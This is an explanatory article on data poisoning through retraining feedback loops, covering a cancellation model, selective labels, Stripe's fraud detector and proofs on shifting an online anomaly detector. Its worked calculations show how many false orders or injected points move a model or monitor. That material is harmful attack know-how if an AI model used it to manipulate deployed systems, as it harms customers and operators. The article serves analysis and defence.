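# How production data can be used to manipulate the future behaviour of machine-learning systems

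## How production outcomes become training data, and how this differs from traditional software

Many organisations keep retraining their machine-learning systems on production data, which is whatever a deployed system produces or collects while real people use it. Retraining means fitting the model again, or adjusting it, with newly collected data. For example, a bank's fraud detector learns from payments that cardholders later dispute, and a spam filter learns from the messages people report. Retraining keeps a model current, but it also lets anyone who can cause an outcome supply training examples. Supplying them deliberately to change what the model learns is called data poisoning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against the automatic generation of signatures for computer worms, and to 2008,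 against spam classification.

An online shop might let customers pay on delivery. It loses money when an order is cancelled, because the goods are already packed, so it trains a model to estimate how likely each order is to be cancelled, using attributes such as delivery district, product type, value and time of day. When the estimate passes a threshold, the shop asks for payment in advance. Its engineers retrain the model every month on recent orders, each marked "completed" or "cancelled". Then someone, perhaps a rival that serves the same streets, places a batch of orders from one district and cancels them all. The orders and cancellations are real, and nobody has broken into the shop's systems. But after the next retraining, the model assigns a higher risk to orders from that district, and residents who have never cancelled an order have to pay in advance.

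### The loop, step by step

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) describes how such a system generally works. A person has characteristics that nobody can observe directly, such as a real intention to accept the parcel. The system measures features *x*, which are imperfect proxies for those characteristics. A learned function turns the features into a prediction, ŷ = *f*(*x*), and a decision rule turns the prediction into a decision, usually by comparing ŷ with a cut-off. The outcome *y* occurs later, and engineers can then add the pair (*x*, *y*) to the data they use to fit the next version of *f*.

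The shop's model scores each order, and the shop either accepts payment on delivery or demands it in advance. The customer then waits for the parcel, cancels, or abandons the purchase when asked to pay in advance. The order system records what happened. Before the next training run, a selection rule determines which records enter the training set and how much weight each one gets. The rule might take every order from the past ninety days (the training window), leave out test orders placed by staff, and count the latest weeks double. Each selected record also needs a label, and *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) defines a label as the value the model seeks to predict from the input. A script can read the label off the order's final status once someone has decided whether a parcel refused at the door counts as a cancellation. The engineers then fit,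 test and release a new version of the model, which starts scoring orders.

Labels can be slow to arrive. Stripe, a payments company, scores card payments for fraud and labels a payment fraudulent if the cardholder later disputes it. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat, describes a model that Stripe would train at the end of December on payments from January to September and validate on payments from October. Stripe leaves out the last sixty days because a cardholder may need that long to notice a strange charge.

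A chatbot can go through the same cycle, with its answer as the decision and a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down as the label. Developers may turn these reactions into a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, or use them for preference tuning, which adjusts the model to make answers people rated well more likely.

The cycle is a feedback loop when the model's decisions shape the data that its next version trains on. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five ways this happens. A decision can change who turns up, as when people with foreign accents give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them and disappear from its training data. It can change people themselves, or only the features that the system measures about them. It can change the outcome, as when a lender makes default more likely by charging a risky borrower more interest. And it can determine which outcomes enter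 the training set, as in hiring, where an employer learns how skilled applicants are only if it hires them.

If records enter the training set regardless of what the model decided, that last kind of loop is absent, and Pagan and colleagues call this an open-loop system with memory. The attack requires only that outcomes become training data, so the cancelled orders work just as well against a shop that retrains on every order it receives. But feedback can keep an error alive or enlarge it after the manipulator has gone.

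*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gave the classic account of this circularity. Technical debt is the programmers' term for maintenance costs that quick work pushes into the future. Sculley and colleagues observed that live learning systems "often end up influencing their own behavior if they update over time", which makes it hard to predict before release how a model will behave. In a direct loop, the model influences the selection of its own future training data. The theoretically correct remedy is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries options it currently rates lower in order to learn about them. Such algorithms do not always scale to the number of possible actions in real products, so the engineers suggested adding some randomness to decisions or keeping part of the data out of the model's reach.

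Sculley and colleagues worried more about hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one program picks the products on a web page, another picks the reviews beside them, and a change to either shifts the clicks from which the other learns. The systems can belong to different companies, and the paper gives the example of two investment firms whose trading models respond to each other's bids. The shop could be in the same position if its courier sets prices with a model trained on cancellation rates. The false cancellations would then reach that model too, and the courier's engineers couldn't see the orders behind them.

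The 2015 paper draws on engineering experience. It does not measure how strong these loops are or consider attackers when discussing them. It does observe that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when engineers update the model infrequently. This gives manipulators who can wait an advantage over those who need quick results.

### Where an outsider can write into the loop

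*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists four levels of attacker access, from weak to strong: reading training data, injecting new examples, modifying existing ones, and corrupting the logic. Someone who merely uses a product as intended can inject examples. That is enough for data poisoning, which NIST defines as an adversary controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. O'Reilly's *Known Security Risks of ML Systems* introduces the attack by pointing out that many models keep collecting data for retraining rather than training once on a static data set.

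An outsider can choose the attributes of a case. For example, whoever places an order decides where it goes, what it contains and when it arrives. This can be enough to steer the model the way an attacker wants even when someone else assigns the label, an attack NIST calls clean-label poisoning.

The outcome is the second part of the training data that an attacker can manipulate. When a customer cancels, a viewer presses "report", or a cardholder disputes a charge, the pipeline turns that act into a label. In the shop, the same person picks the attributes and causes the outcome, but these can be different people. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building products around learned models, uses the example of an image-sharing site whose users report other people's harmless pictures as violent. Those users contribute only the false label, and the site supplies the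 rest of the training example.

The rule for selecting which production records to train on gets less attention. An outsider rarely knows the whole rule, but can often guess parts of it and act accordingly. If the shop trains on a random sample of fixed size, a manipulator can place many orders to displace genuine ones from the sample. If it discards orders that customers abandon before confirming, a manipulator can probe the system with abandoned orders that never enter the training set. If it gives more weight to long-standing accounts, a manipulator can gain influence by opening an account long before using it.

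Kästner's chapter *Security and Privacy* combines these openings in a hypothetical textbook example. An attacker wants a site to take down an image that somebody else posted and that the attacker cannot alter. The attacker uploads a few similar images and flags them as violent, hoping that the next version of the moderation model will misjudge the original. This kind of manipulation is distinctive because the targeted image never appears among the false records.

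How much data an attacker needs depends on the attacker's share, which is the fraction of training examples that the attacker supplies. A model's predictions about a small group depend mainly on that group's records, so the attacker's share of those records matters more than the share of the whole dataset. Fifty false orders are a tiny fraction of a hundred thousand, but they make up a third of the total in a district that otherwise sends a hundred. A large volume of data therefore does not protect a system against manipulation of rare kinds of case.

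Model skewing is a form of poisoning that gradually shifts the line a classifier draws between acceptable and unacceptable inputs. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, included it in a 2023 list of machine-learning security risks. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) describes it as an attack that skews training data through the feedback process.

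Academic catalogues of feedback loops barely cover deliberately causing outcomes to influence how a model is retrained. Pagan and colleagues include a category of adversarial loops, in which people respond strategically to earlier decisions, for instance by opening several credit lines to look more creditworthy. In the 24 papers they reviewed, however, they found adversarial versions only of loops that run through a person's characteristics or measured features. A later restatement, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), covered 27 papers and still listed no adversarial case of the loop that runs through outcomes. This is probably because both reviews concentrate on fairness research, where people game a decision for their own benefit. Security researchers study causing outcomes in order to retrain a model for everybody else, which they treat as a form of poisoning.

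### Missing outcomes

Some outcomes never become training data because the model's own decision prevented them. When a fraud detector blocks a payment, nobody will dispute it, so the record cannot show whether it was fraudulent. The shop has a milder version of this problem, since a customer who leaves when asked to pay in advance might well have accepted the parcel and paid at the door.

When an earlier decision determines whether an outcome is observed, labels exist for only a non-random part of the population. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls this problem selective labels and credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with its formal treatment in machine learning in 2017. It also points to an older medical relative, verification bias, which statisticians described in 1983. Verification bias arises because doctors order the definitive test mostly for patients who already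 look ill. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through bail, a standard example of selective labels. A defendant in detention cannot fail to appear for trial, so past detentions hide the outcomes that a risk-assessment tool is supposed to predict. Lenders face a similar problem and have long tried to infer how refused applicants would have repaid. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind that practice in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

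Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with a very small example how badly retraining can go wrong when it uses only the visible outcomes. Suppose that every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature *x* = −1 and one in ten has *x* = +1. The lender's score is θ*x*, where θ is a single number that training may set anywhere between 0 and some maximum *B*, and the lender accepts everyone who scores at least 0. If the lender could see all outcomes, the average error that training tries to minimise would be

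0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^−θ).

This grows with θ, so training would choose θ = 0, and everyone would score 0 and get a loan. If θ instead starts anywhere above 0, the lender turns away the nine-tenths with *x* = −1 and sees outcomes only for the remaining tenth, all of whom repay. The error on that tenth is log(1 + e^−θ), which shrinks as θ grows, so retraining drives θ up to *B*, as far from the right answer as the model's range allows. This happens even though nobody cheated and no applicant changed.

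The example is a worst case by design, so it doesn't show how often lenders end up there. It does show how manipulation could have a lasting effect. A lender that starts at θ = 0 is safe as long as its data are honest, but someone who pushes θ above zero once can then stop, because the lender's own retraining moves it the rest of the way. The push would have to be large, since by the same formula it takes more than four false defaulters with *x* = −1 for every five genuine applicants.

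A manipulation's effect can outlast the false records, depending on how the engineers retrain the model. Suppose the shop has stopped offering payment on delivery in the targeted district, so genuine residents no longer produce records that would contradict the false ones. If the engineers keep adjusting the existing model, nothing corrects it. If they train a new model from scratch on recent records that no longer include the false orders, the district goes back to the model's default prediction, but the shop lacks the records it would need to check that prediction.

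Manapat recounts that after Stripe had blocked payments with a score above 50 for a year, a new model trained with the same method, features and amount of data performed much worse than its predecessor. Manapat attributes the drop to the earlier model's effect on the data, since the payments it blocked had no outcomes to learn from. Manapat accepts that fraudsters adapt, which is a common explanation for such drops, but rejects it as the reason for one this steep.

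The remedy was to let a random 5 per cent of the would-be blocked payments through and count each of them twenty times in training. Manapat uses invented figures to show how the same method measures performance. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50. The company lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among all the payments scoring above 50. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and were also let through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 per cent. A refined version lets through more of the borderline payments and very few of the highest-scoring ones, and weights each payment by one divided by its chance of being let through.

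Letting through a random share of the payments a model would block, and weighting each to stand in for the rest, corrects the training sample but allows a known amount of extra fraud. It also lets anyone add training data of the kind the model would normally block. If one in twenty of these payments is let through, someone who submits twenty gets one through on average, and that one counts as twenty, so their expected influence is the same as if the model had blocked nothing. If only one in a thousand is let through, a single record counts as a thousand. A selection rule that is statistically sound for honest data can therefore give very few records a lot of influence.

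### The comparison with traditional software

A trained model consists of a fixed calculation and a set of parameters, which are numbers set during training. As long as nobody changes the parameters, the model can be as deterministic as any other program and return the same answer to the same input for years, so predictability is not what distinguishes learned models from ordinary programs.

Ordinary programs can also store values from past events, and people gamed those values long before anyone retrained a model on them. A programmer at the shop could write a rule that any account with three cancellations must pay in advance. The program would keep a counter for each account, and customers would soon learn to open new accounts. Drivers can likewise exploit a fixed formula that sets fares by the number of cars on the road.

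Traditional software and retrained models differ mainly in what use can change. Under the three-cancellations rule, a cancellation changes a counter but not the rule the programmer wrote to read it. In the retrained model, the cancellation helps determine the rule itself, meaning how much the district, the hour and the product type count for every future customer. Formally, the training procedure is also a fixed program, with the parameters as its stored state, but nobody wrote down what those parameters should be. Kästner contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, which a tester can check against the tax code, with one that transcribes speech, for which no document defines the correct output in every case. He also concedes that complete specifications are rare in ordinary software, so on this point the difference is one of degree.

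Because a model uses the same parameters for every case, a false record also affects how it handles inputs that nobody has sent. Sculley and colleagues call the general principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a shift in the values of one input can alter the importance of all the others. If a manipulator creates false cancellations in one district and happens to order in the evening, the model may therefore treat evening orders everywhere slightly differently. An ordinary program can also spread effects, for example by computing an average cancellation rate per district, but a programmer chose that grouping and anyone who reads the code can see it.

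The effect appears with the next release, perhaps weeks after the orders that caused it, so the engineers have little reason to connect the two. Inspecting the code does not help because it has not changed, and comparing the two versions of the model shows only that one long list of numbers has replaced another. Sculley and colleagues noted that compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but that comparable tools for data dependencies were far less common.

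Input checks offer less protection to machine-learning systems than to traditional software. Many attacks on traditional software rely on malformed entries, such as text in a field meant for numbers, which validation can reject. A false order placed to manipulate a model can have a valid address, a product in stock and a correct price. If the customer then cancels it through the proper channel, the label recording the cancellation is also correct. The orders are misleading only as a set, so a check that looks at one record at a time cannot detect the manipulation.

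Finally, the orders can still affect the model after the shop finds and bans the person behind them. The parameters stay the same until somebody retrains the model without the records of those orders, which is possible only if the shop can still identify them. For this purpose, Kästner recommends tracking provenance, the history of where each piece of data came from, but warns that it can conflict with promises of anonymity.

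| | Ordinary program with stored values | Model retrained on production data |
|---|---|---|
| What use can change | Values that a written rule reads | The rule itself |
| Who feels a false record | Usually the account or item it concerns | Anyone with a similar case, including people absent from the data |
| When | Usually at once | After the next retraining and release |
| What a code review shows | The rule in readable form | Unchanged code and new parameters |
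| Checks on single inputs | Stop the malformed entries that many attacks need | Pass the record, because the event really happened |
| After a ban on the account | Its stored values usually go too | The effect stays until engineers retrain without its records |

### Crafted inputs and concept drift

Two other problems produce similar symptoms. One is evasion, in which somebody crafts an input that an unchanged model gets wrong. For example, a fraudster might work out that the shop's model treats small morning orders as low-risk, and place one to get it approved. The model is the same afterwards, and other customers notice no difference. In NIST's classification, poisoning takes place during training and evasion during deployment. Xiong and colleagues use older terms from Barreno and colleagues, calling attacks on the training data causative and attacks on the finished model exploratory.

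In a system that retrains on its own use, the boundary between evasion and poisoning is less firm than their definitions suggest. A fraudulent payment that evades the detector, and that no cardholder disputes within sixty days, enters the next training set labelled "legitimate". The fraudster wanted only the money, but the payment also trains the next version to accept similar ones. The effect is negligible if one person does this, but if many people copy a successful trick, their evasion poisons the training data even though nobody planned it.

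The other problem is concept drift, a change over time in the pattern that a model is meant to learn. For example, a new courier with a bad reputation could increase real cancellations in a district, and a good model should learn to predict them. The survey by Paleyes and colleagues lists feedback loops under monitoring, concept drift under updating and data poisoning under security. In a large company, different teams may well handle these areas, and each may explain the same drop in accuracy differently. Manapat rejects the explanation that Stripe's model was weaker because fraudsters had adapted. Anyone who accepted it would have mistaken the effect of Stripe's own blocking for concept drift.

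Production records alone often cannot show whether a sudden cluster of cancellations from one district reflects what ordinary customers there would do, because the cluster looks the same whether a rival or a bad courier caused it. Kästner cautions that removing outliers has to leave room for changes that are consistent across many users. Engineers can bring in outside evidence with a fixed test set of trusted examples, kept out of the loop, that every new version of the model must handle correctly before release. Such a set would catch a model that had learned from false orders to treat a reliable district as unreliable. It would also block a correct model if the district really had changed, until someone updated the examples.

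## A worked example: steering a model with cancelled orders

An invented example shows how few false orders the shop's rival might need. Suppose each monthly retraining uses only the previous month's orders. The model estimates the share of orders that customers cancel for each type of order, such as evening deliveries to one district. The threshold for prepayment is 15 per cent. Customers place 400 genuine orders of one type each month and cancel 32 of them, or 8 per cent. The rival places extra orders of this type and cancels all of them.

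Each false order adds one to the cancellations and one to the total. After *n* of them, the model's estimate is (32 + *n*)/(400 + *n*), which reaches 0.15 when *n* is at least 28/0.85, or about 32.9. So 33 false orders are enough, because 65 cancellations among 433 orders is 15.0 per cent. After the next release, everyone who places this type of order has to pay in advance.

For *N* genuine orders, a genuine cancellation rate *p* and a threshold *t*, the rival needs

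*n* = *N*(*t* − *p*)/(1 − *t*),

rounded up. The number grows with the volume of genuine orders and with the distance to the threshold. If customers already cancelled 14 per cent of the 400 orders, five false ones would be enough. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, likewise suggest that groups close to a classifier's decision boundary may be easier to attack.

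### Oversampling the cancellations

The rival supplies 7.6 per cent of the orders of this type but 51 per cent of the cancellations (33 of 65). The second figure matters if the engineers give cancellations extra weight. Engineers often oversample rare outcomes, repeating the examples or generating new ones, because a model can otherwise score well by predicting that the outcome never happens. If the shop repeats this type's cancellations until they weigh as much as its completed orders, the rival's share of the training weight rises from 7.6 to about 25 per cent, and most of what the model learns about cancelled orders of this type comes from the rival.

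Generating new examples does not avoid this problem. The best-known method, SMOTE, places each synthetic example at a random point between a rare example and one of its nearest rare neighbours. If the shop paired this type's cancellations at random, about three-quarters of the synthetic ones would be built from at least one false order. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original SMOTE paper, half of them outside computer science.

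Oversampling can also reduce the number of false orders the rival needs, depending on the threshold. Suppose the shop counts every cancellation twice and keeps the threshold at 15 per cent. Without any attack the estimate is already 64/432, or 14.8 per cent, and a single false cancellation raises it to 66/434, or 15.2 per cent. If the engineers raise the threshold to 26.1 per cent to match the doubled weight, the rival needs 33 orders again. Oversampling is therefore dangerous when the shop treats the model's output as a real cancellation rate.

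Engineers may well make that mistake. Intharah and colleagues review several studies in which models trained on rebalanced data overestimated the probability of the rare outcome. In these studies, moving the threshold instead would have found as many rare cases without distorting the probabilities. Of the 110 applications of resampling that they read in full, only two assessed calibration (whether events given a probability of 15 per cent happen about 15 per cent of the time).

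The distortion can be much smaller than in the shop's doubled count. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained two kinds of decision-tree model on five public data sets and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Repeating rare examples until the classes balanced raised the gap from 0.052 to 0.064, and SMOTE raised it to 0.061. The gap grew with the amount of oversampling, while a common accuracy score for the rare class improved, so engineers who watched only that score would have missed the problem. Adjusting the SMOTE models' probabilities on held-out data cut the gap to 0.021. This adjustment would not remove the rival's influence if the shop's held-out records came from the same month, because they would contain false orders too, and the corrected estimate would be 15 per cent instead of 8.

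### What prepayment does to the next month's data

Once the shop demands prepayment, some customers go elsewhere. Suppose genuine orders fall from 400 to 250 and customers cancel 20 of them, which is still 8 per cent. The rival now needs only 21 false orders to keep the rule in place, since 41 of 271 is 15.1 per cent. That is about a third fewer than before, because the model's decision removed many of the genuine orders that would have diluted the false ones.

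This amplification lasts only while the rival keeps placing false orders. If they stop, the next month's estimate returns to 8 per cent and the shop offers payment on delivery again, whereas the lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' example went on drifting without further manipulation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a self-fulfilling loop as one in which the model's decisions confirm its predictions and so produce more of the predicted outcome. Prepayment does not make the shop's customers cancel more often, but it leaves the shop with less evidence that they rarely do.

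Prepayment may even make customers cancel less. According to Amazon's *COD Suppression for RTO*, a guide for Indian sellers on when to hide the cash-on-delivery option, customers typically refuse under 5 per cent of prepaid orders but 20 to 40 per cent of cash-on-delivery orders. If prepayment halved the shop's genuine cancellation rate, customers would cancel 10 of the 250 orders and the rival would need 33 false ones again. If the genuine rate fell to 2 per cent, the rival would need 39, more than at the start, so the loop would dampen the manipulation.

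In practice too, acting on a predicted cancellation can make the prediction wrong. *Predicting Hotel Bookings Cancellation With a Machine Learning Classification Model* (Antonio, de Almeida and Nunes, 2017) describes a system that retrained every day and was used by two Portuguese hotels. Staff contacted some of the guests the model had flagged as likely to cancel. At one hotel, 2 of the 34 guests they contacted cancelled, compared with 23 of the 69 they did not. Staff chose whom to contact, so the contact may explain only part of the difference, and the trial's randomly assigned groups showed no significant difference overall. But the researchers suspected that contacting guests had lowered the model's measured accuracy, because when a guest who would have cancelled stays after a phone call or an email, the correct warning looks like an error.

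*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions mathematically. In its worst case, the people in the sample appear to confirm the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A shop that studies only the customers who stayed could make a similar mistake about those who left.

### A longer training window

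With a training window of twelve months, the shop has 4,800 genuine orders of this type, 384 of them cancelled. The rival must place and cancel 396 false orders to raise the cancellation rate to 15.0 per cent (780 of 5,196). That is twelve times as many as before, but a patient rival can place 33 a month and reach the threshold in the twelfth month. The estimate would fall to 14.5 per cent one month after the rival stopped.

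If a rival instead places all 396 false orders in a single month, the estimate crosses the threshold at the next retraining, and the orders stay in the window for twelve monthly releases without further effort. With a longer window, a quick attack therefore needs more false orders, but its effect also lasts longer. Amazon advises sellers to look at three to six months of shipping data, and a window of that length would require between 99 and 198 false orders in this example. Giving recent records more weight, as the hotel system did, also reduces the number needed. That number is proportional to the length of the window for a model that only counts, but not necessarily for other learning methods.

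### Making a risky type look safe

Completed orders can likewise lower the estimate. Suppose customers cancel 80 of the 400 orders of another type, or 20 per cent, so the shop demands prepayment. Somebody who wants to order expensive goods without paying first could place additional orders of this type and accept every parcel. After *m* of these orders, the estimate is 80/(400 + *m*), which falls below 15 per cent at *m* = 134.

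Lowering the estimate by five points takes 134 completed orders, whereas raising it by seven took only 33 cancelled ones. At a cancellation rate near 15 per cent, a cancellation is much more unusual than a completed order and so moves the average further. The buyer also has to pay for 134 parcels, although reselling the goods may recover part of the money. If the shop oversamples cancellations by counting each one twice and leaves the threshold alone, the buyer needs 587 completed orders.

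Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, uses the term "feedback weaponization" for abusing a feedback mechanism to make something good look bad, and "model skewing" for manoeuvres like the buyer's.

### How the effect reaches similar orders

So far the model has kept a separate count for each type, but a real model usually shares parameters between types. Suppose there are also 200 genuine morning orders a month to the same district, with 16 cancellations, and the model treats morning and evening alike. Its estimate is then based on 600 genuine orders with 48 cancellations. Fifty false evening orders raise the estimate to 98 of 650, or 15.1 per cent, and morning customers have to prepay although the rival never placed a morning order.

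Attacking the two types separately would also have taken 50 orders, 33 for one and 17 for the other, so pooling doesn't reduce the number the rival needs. Most models fall between separate counts and full pooling, and in these models the types close to the threshold are the most exposed. A similar type with a genuine rate of 14 per cent crosses the threshold if just one point of the target's seven-point rise carries over.

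Jagielski and colleagues tested how much false training examples affect predictions about people who are not in the training data. One experiment used a small neural network that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers chose groups by education, race and gender, added training records with a group's attributes but the wrong income label, and measured the model's errors on group members who were not in the training data. Adding half as many false records as the group had genuine ones raised the error rate by 10 percentage points on average in the ten worst-hit groups and by 31 points in the worst.

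Those are the most vulnerable groups, and the attacker supplied a third of their records, compared with the rival's 7.6 per cent. But the attack had to reverse the model's answer, while the shop's rival only has to move an estimate by seven points. The experiments also suggest that the damage can stay contained. In an image-recognition test, adding 126 false examples to 25,000 genuine ones produced a 74 per cent error rate in one group of pictures, while accuracy on the rest stayed about the same. When a model can tell the targeted group apart from its neighbours, its predictions for the neighbours may change little.

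### The same orders under a hand-written rule

If the shop instead used a version of the three-cancellations rule that blocks the account, the rival would need eleven accounts to cancel 33 orders and would lose all eleven, but the terms for every other customer would not change.

A hand-written rule offers this protection only if it counts each account separately. Amazon suggests hiding cash on delivery in postcodes where customers refuse more than 30 per cent of such orders. If a postcode has 400 of these orders and a refusal rate of 20 per cent, another 58 orders, all refused, raise the rate above 30 per cent with no machine learning involved. The seller can at least see where the effect stops, because the rule applies to a named postcode. Other rules aren't affected by false cancellations until somebody revises them. *DyCOD* (Deep et al., 2023), which covers work on a food-delivery platform,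 reports that the limit on cash orders is typically a single figure for a whole city or postcode, and that business teams set it by rule of thumb.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example leaves out the cost of false orders. Cancelling before dispatch may cost the rival nothing, but a parcel refused at the door costs the shop shipping in both directions. Amazon uses 100 rupees per failed delivery as an illustration. At that rate, 33 refusals would cost the shop 3,300 rupees before the model changed. A cancellation fee would pass some of the cost to the rival, but also to genuine customers who cancel. Once the prepayment rule applies, the rival also has to pay in advance for the 21 orders a month that keep the rule in place, and wait for refunds.

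The example also leaves out who places the orders. In 2014 the ride-hailing company Lyft alleged that recruiters for its competitor Uber had ordered and cancelled more than 5,500 rides in ten months. The Next Web's *Uber denies Lyft accusation that its employees canceled thousands of rides* (2014) reported Lyft's claim that one recruiter had cancelled 1,524 rides from 22 accounts that shared a phone number. Uber denied the accusation, and nothing in the report suggests that the cancellations changed a model. But if Lyft's claim is right, a rival can produce far more cancellations than the shop's example requires, and a shared phone number can link accounts that look separate. A cap on training records per customer would help only if the shop could link such accounts.

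Real models also use many more attributes. Cashfree, an Indian payments company, uses phone numbers, delivery addresses, the contents of the basket, the merchant's past transactions and more than ten other inputs to score the risk that a customer will refuse a parcel. Merchants can restrict high-risk orders to prepayment. Extra attributes can hinder the rival. If all the false orders come from new accounts, a model that includes account age may assign higher risk only to new accounts in that district, and the rival would have to imitate long-standing residents to harm them. Extra attributes can also help the rival, because some models use cancellation rates as inputs. The hotel system replaced the names of travel agencies and corporate clients with numbers that included their odds of cancellation, so a batch of false bookings through one agency would alter an input as well as the labels.

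Finally, nobody in the example looks at the data before retraining. If customers decide independently, the monthly number of genuine cancellations has a standard deviation of about five, so a jump from 32 to 65 would be obvious to anyone who checked this type of order. But 33 false orders among 100,000 would raise the shop's overall cancellation rate only from 8 to 8.03 per cent.

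## What can be proved about the reach of injected data

The shop's rival followed one plan against one model, while a proof can cover every possible plan. Researchers set limits on what an attacker can do, find the most damaging plan within those limits and calculate how far it moves the model. The conclusion is certain if the assumptions hold, but most known results concern very simple learners, which compute an average or add up weighted attributes.

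### A detector that follows its own data

Anomaly detectors look for network traffic that differs from what a server normally receives. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses one of the simplest. It treats each request as a point in space and raises an alarm when a new point lies more than a fixed radius from the centre, which is the average of past points. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector adds each point it accepts to its data, without anyone checking it first, and recalculates the centre.

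The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that currently lies outside the radius. They cannot alter stored data, but they can send requests. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the position of the centre. Anyone who can intercept the same traffic can compute roughly the same average, which makes this assumption more plausible. The most effective injected point lies on the line from the centre to the malicious request, exactly at the edge of the accepted region. The detector accepts this point, which moves the centre and the accepted region slightly towards the target, so the next point can lie a little farther out.

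Displacement, *D*, is the distance the centre has moved in the attacker's direction, divided by the radius. Suppose the detector starts with *n* genuine points and never discards any. The first injected point lies one radius from the centre and makes up 1/(*n* + 1) of the data, so it moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 1) radii. The next moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* injected points,

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

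Nelson and Joseph had already studied this case in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof. The formula implies that moving the centre by *D* radii takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) injected points. This number grows exponentially with the distance because each injected point is averaged with all the earlier ones, so later points move the centre less.

If the detector instead keeps a fixed number of points, *n*, and discards one whenever it accepts another, later points have as much influence as earlier ones. Each moves the centre by 1/*n* radii, so the displacement after *i* injected points is *i*/*n* radii. The figures for *n* = 1,000 show that the difference between the two detectors is very large for distant targets and almost zero for close ones.

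| Distance to move the centre, in radii | Injected points needed with unlimited memory | Injected points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

The result *i*/*n* is exact for a detector that makes room by removing the equivalent of its current average, and it holds on average if the detector discards points at random. Kloft and Laskov argue that dropping the oldest point, as a training window does, is no safer. They also examined a rule in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour, so that the stored data stay varied. In simulations with 100 initial points, the displacement grew linearly, and faster the more dimensions the data had. With many dimensions, this rule protected the detector less well than removing the average did. In a test on 250 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of malicious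 request, the attacker never had to replace more than 35 per cent of the original number of points.

### The price of forgetting

Unlimited memory makes a detector harder to manipulate, but the detector also adapts more slowly to real change. If it has stored 100,000 points and normal traffic then shifts to a new average, it takes another 100,000 points to bring the centre halfway there. With a window of the latest 1,000 points, the centre reaches the new average after 1,000. The engineers made the detector learn continuously so that it could adapt like this, and the attacker exploits the same property. A larger window slows both the attack and the adaptation to real change, just as a twelve-month window made the shop's rival place twelve times as many orders.

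*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) finds the same conflict in a broader family of models. In continual learning, a model trains on one batch of data after another. In the methods Hu and Duan analyse, a penalty keeps each new version of the model close to the previous one. A stronger penalty preserves more of what the model has learned but makes it harder for the model to adapt. They prove that if an attacker can poison a constant fraction of the batches and shift their pattern, there are cases in which no choice of penalty guarantees that the model approaches the best achievable accuracy. This is because a deliberately shifted batch can look exactly like one that reflects a real change in the world, so a penalty that limits the attacker's influence also limits the model's ability to learn from real changes. The guarantee also fails if the attacker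 only adds random noise, provided the noise can grow without limit as the batches accumulate.

Guarantees are possible again when the attacker is weaker. If the attacker can reach only a fixed number of batches, no matter how many follow, engineers can compare consecutive updates and reject suspicious ones, and the model then recovers even from extreme poisoning. If the attacker can reach many batches but can add only limited noise that averages out to zero, a well-chosen penalty is enough for a guarantee. The rival's cancelled orders fit neither description, since they push the estimate in one direction and can recur every month. The negative result is still a worst-case one, so it shows that hopeless cases exist but not how common they are. It also does not cover methods that keep old examples and train on them again.

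### A ceiling set by the attacker's share

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. A real attacker shares the stream with everyone else. Suppose a fraction *v* of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest from genuine traffic, whose average stays at the original centre. An injected point pushes the centre outwards by 1/*n* radii. A genuine point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average, so the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. Push and pull balance when

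*v* = (1 − *v*)*D*, or *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*).

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement of the centre rises towards this value but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies 5 per cent of new points, the limit is 0.053 radii, and at 10 per cent it is 0.111. The limit reaches one radius when the attacker supplies half of all new points, and three radii at three-quarters. If the attacker controls the whole stream, by contrast, unlimited memory slows the displacement but does not limit it.

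The centre approaches the ceiling quickly. With a window of 1,000 points and an attacker who supplies 5 per cent of new points, it gets halfway after about 730 new points, fewer than 40 of them from the attacker. After that, continuing the attack gains very little. The shop's estimate has a similar limit, which depends on the rival's share of the orders and not on how long the rival continues.

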